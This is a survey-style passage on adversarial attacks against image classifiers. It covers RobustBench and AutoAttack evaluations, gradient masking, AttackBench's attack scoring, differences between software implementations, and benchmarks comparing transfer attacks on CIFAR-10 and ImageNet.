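On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack or tied for strongest on all nine models, which suggests that some of these networks mask their gradients slightly.

Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to defenses that make random choices, mainly by averaging the gradient over 20 passes. In all nine of their tests on such defenses, accuracy was lower than reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

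### What RobustBench accepts

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a new entry needs a public paper, and its designers normally have to share the trained weights so that the maintainers can run the test. The leaderboard also lists a "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower than AutoAttack's figure if anyone has found a stronger attack.

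The rules exclude three kinds of model:

- **Models whose gradients are mostly zero**, for example because they round their inputs. Attackers have to adapt BPDA to each one.
- **Models that make random choices when classifying.** Averaging gradients isn't always enough to fool them. The model may also give the same image different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy no longer has its usual meaning.
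- **Models that solve an optimization problem for each input**, for example to clean the image first, which makes backpropagation very difficult or expensive.

Thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, would each break one of these rules. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the exclusions if a reliable standard test becomes available. A defense's absence from the leaderboard therefore doesn't show that it fails.

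### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models and one undefended model for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the undefended model and some of the main advances.

| Model | Year | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
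| Extra unlabeled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and extra images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Each model is dated by its conference publication, except the 2020 model, which is dated by its preprint. The best model still fails on more than a quarter of the test images. Progress has slowed, with robust accuracy rising about 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries but only about eight in the next four years.

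The 73.71% record appears to have stood since. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 model first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose when they are defended, found no model newer than 2024 anywhere on RobustBench. The leaderboard may therefore miss recent defenses that nobody has submitted.

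The four defenses at the bottom have almost no robustness. ClusTR, which clusters the training data, has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Jacobian regularization, which trains the network's input gradients, has 0.26%, although its paper reported 15.5%. A defense that separates the classes in the network's internal layers has 0.28%, although its paper reported 32.3%. Manifold regularization has 1.35%. All four classify at least 89% of unmodified images correctly.

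### Where AutoAttack overstates robustness

Some defenses modify a model that is already robust. If the modification interferes with AutoAttack, the model can appear more robust even if it has become easier to fool. The clearest example is MeanSparse, which replaces values inside a trained network with their average when they are close to it. Small changes to those values then have no effect, so the derivative there is zero, as it is with rounding.

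Applied to the best model on the leaderboard, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that combined APGD with BPDA lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's figure. RobustBench ranks models by best known robust accuracy, so it puts MeanSparse second. The same pattern appears in two other entries:

| Modification | Original model, AutoAttack | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, best known attack |
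|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on a 2021 model | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In the third case, the stronger result came from adding adversarial examples built on the original model, without the new block. In all three, the modified model's best known figure is lower than the original's. This shows that the apparent gains came from the test. It doesn't prove that the modifications did harm, because an adaptive attack might lower the original models' figures too.

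RobustBench automatically warns that a result may be unreliable when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after testing the k-winners-take-all model, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. But the warning only detects models that random search can fool. The leaderboard marks k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE model as potentially unreliable, but does not mark either version of MeanSparse.

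The gap can be much larger for defenses that RobustBench excludes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tests a defense that adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, and the images that fooled it visibly resembled the wrong class, as is common with robust models. The table shows its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

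| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a version that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random choices | 27.5% |
| Also more averaging, tuned step counts and a logit loss | 11.3% |

The largest single improvement came from taking a simple average of the layers' predictions while building the adversarial examples, instead of combining them with the original rule, which had masked the gradients. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 100 images were used, but a drop of 50 points is far too large to be chance.

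Researchers can also overstate an attack's success. Some of the same researchers did so in an earlier version of their report, because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. For the corrected version, they saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Defended models are usually less accurate on unmodified images than undefended models. Bunzel measured this drop in accuracy for all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards, comparing each with the best undefended model for the same test set and with an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages, with the drops in percentage points.

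| Test set and budget | Models | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Behind best undefended model | Behind similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

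The comparison with similar architectures gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the defense itself, because the best undefended models often use newer designs or far more training data. The architecture comparison is still approximate, since Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for 94 of the models. When only exact matches are counted, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points, though the lower figure comes from just ten models.

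The averages include old and weak defenses, so they don't describe the best ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under L∞ average 93.65% accuracy on unmodified images, 5.85 points behind the best undefended model. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gap is still 21.2 points. One caption in *VanillaBench* says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% accuracy on unmodified images, but the paper's own tables contradict this.

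Bunzel uses AutoAttack's figures throughout and therefore calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model. Using the best known figure for every model would change that ranking but lower the average robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 under L∞ by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### How far more training can go

The 2024 record came from a study of whether more computation could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic images, the main formula is

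> loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become, and the researchers estimated that it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder. Scaling up further gave the record of 73.71%.

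The researchers estimated that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and the experiments covered only one family of networks and one training method. The result is better evidence that scaling up this method is impractical than that no method can exceed 90%.

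To find out what might cause such a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions. The people labeled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 44%. If people recognized all the other 7,371 images, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

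The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. This supports Sharif and colleagues' earlier argument that an attack can change what an image shows while staying within its norm budget. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

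That correction is probably too generous. The team looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, so removing them could only raise the model's score. AutoAttack also stops working on an image once it has fooled the model, and another perturbation within the budget might have fooled the model while leaving the object recognizable. The results therefore support a score of at most 79.49% on a test that counts only recognizable images.

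The human figures are also rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and they misjudged more than a tenth of the original images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The researchers leave open how often norm-bounded attacks produce invalid images on other test sets.

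## Surveys and benchmarks that compare the attacks, 2018 to 2026

RobustBench compares models using a fixed set of attacks. Comparing the attacks themselves requires running many of them on the same models and images with the same amount of computation. Only benchmarks do this. Literature surveys, which are far more common, collect other researchers' published results.

### What literature surveys can show

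Published success rates come from experiments too different to rank the attacks. FGSM fooled a network on 89.4% of MNIST digits, PGD caused a 54.2% error rate on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and C&W succeeded in every attempt by its designers. PGD's rate is the lowest, but FGSM was allowed perturbations eight times as large and faced no defense, and C&W had no limit on perturbation size.

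Surveys tend to describe attacks and judge their strength only roughly. Akhtar and Mian (2018) wrote an early survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, which *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning* recommends as a comprehensive introduction. They rated each attack's strength in asterisks and gave C&W more than FGSM, but they based the ratings on their impression of the literature, not on a common test.

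In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues present FGSM and PGD as early methods that later researchers extended with momentum, adaptive step sizes and better transfer. Their formula for the attack success rate doesn't include a budget. For models that locate or outline objects in a picture, they list different measures, such as the loss of overlap between the predicted and true outlines. Results for these tasks can't be measured on the same scale as results for classifiers.

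A short survey by Jha (2025), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls C&W "highly effective" against both defensive distillation and adversarial training, but gives no success rates for FGSM, PGD or C&W. The claim about distillation is well supported, but the one about adversarial training is weaker, because PGD with the C&W loss was slightly less effective than ordinary PGD against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Jha also confuses BPDA with averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image.

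### Three answers from one small comparison

Rerunning the attacks doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Luján-Mora and colleagues, 2024) tested FGSM, PGD and C&W on one network, VGG16, with pictures of dogs. The abstract calls C&W "less effective" than FGSM, but it also reports that accuracy fell by an average of 25% under FGSM and PGD and by 35% under C&W, which would make C&W the most effective.

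The detailed results don't settle the matter. The paper reports accuracies and the number of images in each of two classes that the network classified correctly. The last column shows those counts divided by the 400 images.

| Attack | Drop stated in the abstract | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82% | 91% |
| FGSM | 25% | 65% | 75% |
| PGD | 25% | 68% | 80% |
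| C&W | 35% | 70% | 80% |

C&W is the strongest attack in the first column, the weakest in the second, and tied with PGD in the third. The paper describes the 70% under C&W as an improvement because it compares that figure with the 68% under PGD, not with the original 82%.

The attacks' settings would have made a ranking unreliable even with consistent figures. FGSM had a budget of 0.3 and PGD only 0.1. C&W visibly distorted the colors of the example picture, so its perturbation was probably much larger than usual. C&W also took less time per image than 40 steps of PGD (18.8 milliseconds against 26.5), which suggests that it ran for a few dozen steps at most, rather than the thousands its designers had used.

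*Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) compared six attacks, including these three, using a single software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Using one library avoids some inconsistencies, but an attack can do badly because of how the library implements it.

### DEEPSEC and robustness curves

DEEPSEC (Ling and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt at a common testing platform. According to Cinà and colleagues, it ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models and used 12 measures to judge how useful the attacks were.

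Carlini argued in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, published the same year, that no conclusions could be drawn from DEEPSEC's results. DEEPSEC had tested defenses with adversarial examples built on undefended models, so it measured transfer rather than what an attacker with the defended model's weights could do. Faulty code had made some attacks and defenses look weaker than they were. DEEPSEC had also scored each defense by its average result across all the attacks rather than its worst result.

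Cinà and colleagues add that DEEPSEC used one arbitrary perturbation budget and had no overall measure for ranking attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) plotted accuracy against a range of budgets and against the number of attack steps. Two defenses could swap rank along either curve, so a test at one setting could not establish which was more robust.

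These curves give more information but are hard to turn into a ranking. Readers have to compare them by eye, and the curve starts higher for a model with higher accuracy on unmodified images.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench turns such curves into a score for each attack. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the attacks' designers. They ran them, untargeted and with default settings where possible, on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images. The procedure has five steps:

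1. Count every forward and backward pass an attack makes. After 2,000 passes per image, return a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so that the attack makes no further progress.
2. Keep the smallest successful perturbation found along the way, even if the attack's own code returns a different one.
3. For a fixed-budget attack, search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Under L∞, start at 1/255 and double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success. Once the answer lies between two budgets, narrow the gap by repeated halving.
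4. For each image, record the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found.
5. Compare each attack's curve of robust accuracy with the curve for these best-known perturbations.

The search in step 3 usually consists of ten attempts that share the 2,000 passes, so PGD gets about 100 steps per attempt.

The optimality score compares areas under the two curves. Let M be the smallest budget at which the best-known perturbations fool the model on every image. The largest possible area is the model's accuracy without an attack multiplied by M, and

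> score = (largest area − attack's area) ÷ (largest area − best-known area).

Suppose a model correctly classifies three images, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have sizes 1, 2 and 3. The attack being scored needs sizes 1, 3 and 3. The area under each curve is the average perturbation size, which is 2 for the best-known results and 2.33 for the attack. With a budget of 3, the largest possible area is 3, so the attack scores (3 − 2.33) ÷ (3 − 2) = 0.67. An attack that always matched the best-known result would score 1, and one that never succeeded within the budget would score 0.

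The formula gives a failure on an image the same score as a success with a perturbation of size M. If the attack had found no adversarial example for the second image, its score would still be 0.67. The failure would, however, lower the success rate at an unlimited budget, which AttackBench reports separately.

Cinà and colleagues report the scores as percentages, averaged over five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network, one with a mathematically certified defense, two with different kinds of adversarial training, and one with the k-winners-take-all defense, which masks the network's gradients. The ImageNet models are an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.

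### PGD, C&W and the choice of norm

The table gives CIFAR-10 scores for the best-known attacks. The L∞ scores come from the main results. The L2 scores are averages of the per-model scores in the extended version of Cinà and colleagues' paper, using the best-scoring implementation of each attack.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | 97.6 | 92.2 |
| BIM | 94.6 | 88.3 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 83.0 |
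| FGSM | 62.9 | 38.2 |
| C&W | 62.5 | 81.8 |
| DeepFool | 46.8 | 40.7 |

C&W's strength depends on the norm. Under L2, it did almost as well as PGD. Under L∞, it did no better than FGSM, although it used nearly all of its 2,000 passes and FGSM used only about 60. This partly agrees with C&W's designers, who had found only a small advantage over BIM under L∞.

FGSM also benefits because AttackBench searches for the smallest successful budget for each image, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used one budget for all images. Even so, FGSM's lead over DeepFool comes mostly from two of the defended models. On the undefended network, DeepFool scored 67.0 and FGSM 56.2.

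BIM's score comes from the Foolbox library and PGD's from AdvLib, and the default settings may differ too, so BIM's lead over PGD doesn't mean that PGD's random start is harmful.

Several less familiar attacks ranked highest in other norms. These are the best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results for each norm:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
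| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
| L∞ | APGD, targeted, 97.6 | APGD, targeted, 99.2 |

Sigma-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks, while APGD is a fixed-budget attack that did well once AttackBench added the budget search. Nearly all the high-ranking attacks rescale or project the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size. Every first-place attack varied its step size. Few of the best attacks used momentum or Adam, the optimizer in C&W.

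No attack scored 100, so each missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. This supports running several attacks and counting the worst result for each image, as AutoAttack does.

### Different code for the same attack

The choice of software library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. The averages for five implementations of C&W under L2 ranged from 64.8 (TorchAttacks) to 81.8 (AdvLib). For BIM under L2, Foolbox's implementation averaged 88.3 and ART's averaged 22.6. Someone who compared PGD and BIM using only ART would conclude that BIM was a very poor L2 attack.

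The most striking example in the paper is APGD under L1 on CIFAR-10, where the designers' code scored 90.9 and ART's scored 26. Cinà and colleagues attributed the gap to ART restarting the attack five times at each budget, which used up the passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. The designers' code ran the attack once at each budget. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in the attack itself, since the 90.9 is for the special L1 version of APGD that Croce and Hein introduced in 2021.

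Some implementations of C&W and FAB also use two backward passes where one is enough. They calculate the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract one from the other, but subtracting the logits first gives the same result.

The gap for APGD on ImageNet is harder to explain. AdvLib's version scored 97.0 under L∞, and the designers' original code scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original code uses cross-entropy. But on CIFAR-10 the original code with cross-entropy scored 97.5, slightly better than AdvLib's version, so the loss alone is unlikely to account for the 58-point gap on ImageNet.

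TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool could crash when it processed several images at once. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, crashed while returning the image to the allowed range.

TorchAttacks' APGD failed without crashing when it ran on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images. It made one forward pass, computed no gradients and was counted as successful only on images that the model already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it scored 98.5 under L∞ and was among the best attacks. A researcher who tested a new defense with the batched version would have found no loss of accuracy.

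In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the project, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn against using attacks from a software library without checking them first. They are particularly concerned about safety tests and regulation, because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

### How far to trust the ranking

The limit on passes forced Cinà and colleagues to shorten C&W's usual search, which probably hurt some versions, but it can't fully explain the attack's low L∞ score. AdvLib's L∞ version scored 94.9 on one adversarially trained model and 0.6 on the other, even though it fooled the second model on every image and stopped after about 600 passes, well short of the limit. The best-known perturbations for that model were about 1/255 at most, and C&W's were much larger. Without that model, the AdvLib version's average would have been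 78.6 instead of 63.0.

The benchmark has only five CIFAR-10 models, so one unusual model can change an attack's rank. AdvLib's version of FAB scored between 96.6 and 98.4 under L∞ on four of them, but only 0.6 on k-winners-take-all. This lowered its average to about 78, below BIM's 94.6. Without k-winners-take-all, FAB would have averaged 97.8 and BIM 97.5. Including a model with masked gradients helps find attacks that work on many kinds of defense, but ordinary and adversarially trained models need a different ranking.

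The best-known perturbation is also only the smallest that any tested attack found, so an attack's score depends on which other attacks were tested. In the example with three images, if a new attack finds a perturbation of 0.5 for the first image, where the previous best was 1, the older attack's score falls from 0.67 to 0.57 although the attack hasn't changed. Scores in different norms are therefore hard to compare. AttackBench ran 42 implementations under L2 on CIFAR-10 but only six under L0, so σ-zero's 98.4 partly reflects the small number of attacks it was compared with.

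Some team members had also designed attacks that did well. Cinà led the work on σ-zero, Rony on DDN and Pintor on FMN, and Rony and Ben Ayed wrote AdvLib. The budget of 1,000 steps was the same as in several of the team's earlier papers. The code is public and the score follows a fixed formula, so other researchers can check whether a different budget would change the ranking.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but testing the 102 implementations they list on five CIFAR-10 models and the 35 on four ImageNet models would make 650. This discrepancy doesn't affect the scores, but another might. The batched version of TorchAttacks' APGD fooled none of the models on any image they had classified correctly, so it should have scored 0 under the formula, but the extended version lists L∞ scores for it between 56 and 66. Scores may therefore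 be unreliable for attacks that fail on many images, including ART's L∞ version of C&W, which succeeded on 86.2% of images. The highest-ranked attacks succeeded on almost every image, so any such error would affect their scores much less.

Researchers can add a new attack to AttackBench's online leaderboard by running it themselves and uploading the size of the perturbation for each image. AttackBench then updates the best-known perturbations and recalculates all the scores without rerunning the older attacks. The published scores therefore depend on which attacks were available at the time.

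### SDM and the remaining room for improvement

Since AttackBench, researchers have continued to look for better losses. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, start from a weakness of cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. They give an example from CIFAR-10 in which two perturbed versions of the same image have these probabilities:

| Version | Correct class | Highest other class | Cross-entropy | Result |
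|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a failed attack | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.20 | Classified correctly |
| From a successful attack | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.06 | Misclassified |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can select an image that the model still classifies correctly over one that fools it. This happens when the probability taken from the correct class is spread over several wrong classes and none of them overtakes it. On one adversarially trained network, C&W succeeded and PGD failed on 190 of the 10,000 test images, and PGD's images had higher cross-entropy on average.

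Sequential difference maximization (SDM) first lowers the probability of the correct class. It then lowers the second-highest probability, the third-highest and so on in several stages, while trying to raise the probability of the leading wrong class above that of the correct one. With 500 steps, it goes through five stages four times.

The researchers tested the attack on models each trained with one of four kinds of adversarial training. The table gives average success rates for one network design on CIFAR-10. PGD, C&W and SDM each ran for 500 steps, and APGD ran ten times for 50 steps each.

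| Attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% | 61.1% |
| APGD | 50.1% | 62.0% |
| C&W | 52.5% | 52.1% |
| SDM | 54.3% | 67.6% |
| AutoAttack | 54.6% | – |

SDM nearly matches AutoAttack's success rate with 15% to 20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet model, AutoAttack took 112 hours and succeeded on 70.5% of images, while SDM took three hours and succeeded on 70.3%. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 percentage points.

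SDM's lead over APGD is less impressive than it looks. APGD and PGD may both have used cross-entropy, since their results stay within about a point of each other, and Croce and Hein had already made APGD considerably stronger by switching it to the DLR loss. Under L∞, SDM leads C&W, whose loss also takes the highest other class into account, by only 1.8 points.

C&W's results here differ from those in AttackBench, but the two studies ran different versions of the attack. In the main tests here, C&W beat PGD in 23 of 24 L∞ comparisons and lost all 24 under L2, while in AttackBench it did much better under L2 than under L∞. AttackBench ran C&W as a minimum-norm attack, whereas Liu, Hu and colleagues kept its perturbations within a fixed budget, as in PGD, which makes their L∞ version similar to PGD with a different loss. Their L2 version also appears to have been faulty or badly tuned. On a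 PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, its success rate leveled off at 94.7% as the budget grew from 2 to 3, while PGD's reached 99.99%. C&W's L∞ advantage also didn't extend to ImageNet, where PGD did better on five of six models.

Whether SDM or APGD is stronger also depends on the budget. In the results of Liu, Hu and colleagues, APGD was slightly ahead at 12 of 24 budgets, mostly the larger ones, although they write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, SDM led by 1.5 points at 8/255, and APGD led by 0.3 points at 16/255.

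## Measuring transfer on equal terms, 2022 to 2026

A fair comparison of transfer attacks has to control the surrogate as well as the target, budget and computation, but early studies chose these differently. Liu et al. (2016) and Dong et al. (2017), for example, used different budgets and mostly different networks. Petrov and Hospedales criticized this inconsistency in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) and tried to correct it. They ran FGSM, BIM and C&W on VGG and Inception networks with deliberately strong settings, clipped all perturbations in L∞, and measured how similar the altered images were to the originals.

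### Unequal computation and weak baselines

Newer attacks often used more computation, which was a less obvious problem for fair comparison. At each step, many of them average the gradients from several altered copies of the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues began comparing such attacks in 2022 and published a larger evaluation, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), with 23 attacks at an L∞ budget of 16/255. They judged only half of the earlier comparisons fair.

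One example is variance tuning (VT), a 2021 attack that adds random noise to each copy of the image. Diverse inputs (DI), a 2019 attack, randomly resizes and pads the image. With 20 copies per step for both attacks, examples built on Inception v3 fooled ResNet-50 on 76.5% of images using DI and 68.6% using VT. VT had looked better when DI used only one copy and reached 65.4%.

When every attack used five altered copies of the image, DI beat four later attacks of the same kind on all four undefended target networks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to DI's more varied copies. They measured variety by how much each alteration changed the surrogate's highest logit. DI changed it by 0.23 and VT by 0.00009. This measure fits Admix's results less well. Admix, which blends in a little of another picture, changed the logit by −0.035, the second-largest change in magnitude, but transferred worst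 of the five on all four networks.

Momentum attacks transferred best within about ten steps and sometimes got worse after that, while most other iterative attacks needed around 50. A test that stops every attack after ten steps can therefore favor momentum attacks.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, which covers more than 30 attacks and uses ten networks as surrogates. Li, Guo and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 5,000 ImageNet images that all the targets classified correctly, and reported the targets' accuracy under attack.

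Researchers tested whether VT and two other attacks succeeded because of the ideas their designers had proposed. For each attack, they built a plain version that altered the image in the same way and computed the same number of gradients but left out the proposed idea. All three plain versions transferred better than the originals.

Li and colleagues also searched for the best combination of existing techniques. The best one added noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a form of momentum. It reduced the targets' average accuracy to 42.4%, compared with 91.6% for BIM. Other techniques helped much less when added to this combination than when added to BIM. For example, neuron attribution (NAA), which attacks the internal features that matter most to the surrogate, lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points when added to BIM, but raised it slightly,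 from 42.4% to 42.6%, when added to the best combination.

The choice of surrogate mattered as much as many of the techniques. Under the same combination, average target accuracy was 32.7% with a vision transformer (ViT-B) as the surrogate, 35.7% with ResNet-50 and 58.6% with Inception v3. With BIM, however, ResNet-50 was the best of the ten surrogates.

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks that train a neural network to generate perturbations were the strongest overall, while Li and colleagues found that their combination of techniques easily beat all of these attacks. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues tested each technique separately and allowed twice the budget. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) added a smaller benchmark of ten attacks.

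### More than 100 attacks on the same targets

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is broader, covering more than 100 untargeted attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps for iterative attacks. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested the adversarial examples on eight ordinary models, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defenses: an adversarially trained model, a model that classifies many noisy copies of the image, and three methods that clean the image first.

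The table shows success rates for some of the attacks built on ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues' averages include the surrogate, so the last column gives the average over the other 12 models.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | Average, all 13 | Average, other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
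| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| DI | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| VT | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 88.7% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

FGSM fooled the surrogate, the model the attacks were built on, half as often as BIM did, but it fooled VGG-16 much more often than BIM did. An attack's success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers. Including the surrogate in the average reduces FGSM's lead over BIM from 7.0 points over the other 12 models to 2.6 points over all 13.

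These rates aren't comparable with those from other benchmarks, even at the same perturbation budget. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, PGD examples built on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 on 43.6% of images, while BIM's rate in this benchmark was only 17.7%. The number and size of the steps may account for some of the gap. How the surrogate was trained may also matter, because Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights that they describe as more robust.

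### What raises transfer

Momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, raised BIM's average on the other 12 models from 21.7% to 33.1%. The 2017 comparison had not shown whether momentum helps because it uses more of the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues' image-quality measurements imply that MI-FGSM's perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 14.6/255, compared with 10.0/255 for PGD, although both had the same L∞ limit. Larger perturbations may therefore explain part of momentum's benefit, but they can't explain DI's, because its perturbations were only 10.2/255 and transferred better than MI-FGSM's.

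Another approach, used by VT, is to average gradients from several points near the current image, so that the peculiarities of any single point partly cancel. VT's designers describe it as correcting the current gradient by the difference between that gradient and the average of its neighbors. But in Wang and colleagues' formula, the current gradient cancels out, leaving only the neighbors' average. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that plain averaging over noisy copies works at least as well.

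Other attacks look for a flat optimum, a region where the surrogate's loss stays high when the image changes slightly. Suppose the surrogate's loss reaches 6 at a narrow peak but falls to 1 a short distance away, while on a broad hill it reaches 5 and stays above 4 over the same distance. If the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by that distance, the image at the narrow peak gives the target a loss of 1. The image at the top of the hill transfers better, giving the target a loss above 4, even though its loss on the surrogate is lower.

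PGN searches for flat regions of the loss by penalizing long gradients, which indicate steep slopes. MEF samples points near the image and tries to raise the loss at the point where it is lowest. MEF had the highest average of the 27 attacks that Wang and colleagues class as gradient-based, and PGN had the second highest. But GNP, which also penalizes long gradients, averaged only 43.6%. MEF's success may come partly from averaging gradients over several nearby points.

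Altering the image before computing the gradient has a similar purpose. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions will fail on a resized or shifted copy, so the attack has to find one that doesn't. Recent attacks use more elaborate changes than DI. BSR cuts the image into blocks that it shuffles and rotates, and averaged 74.0%. L2T chooses a combination of changes at each step and averaged 76.4%. OPS, from 2025, combines many kinds of changes with random perturbations and had the highest average in the benchmark. It succeeded on 90.6% of images even against the vision transformer, whose design differs greatly from the surrogate's.

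TI, which shifts the image, had an average success rate of 38.8%, almost the same as the 38.3% for MI-FGSM, but the results varied by target. TI did worse than MI-FGSM on three of the four transformer-type models, the exception being ViT, but raised the success rate against a diffusion-based defense from 13.3% to 32.3%.

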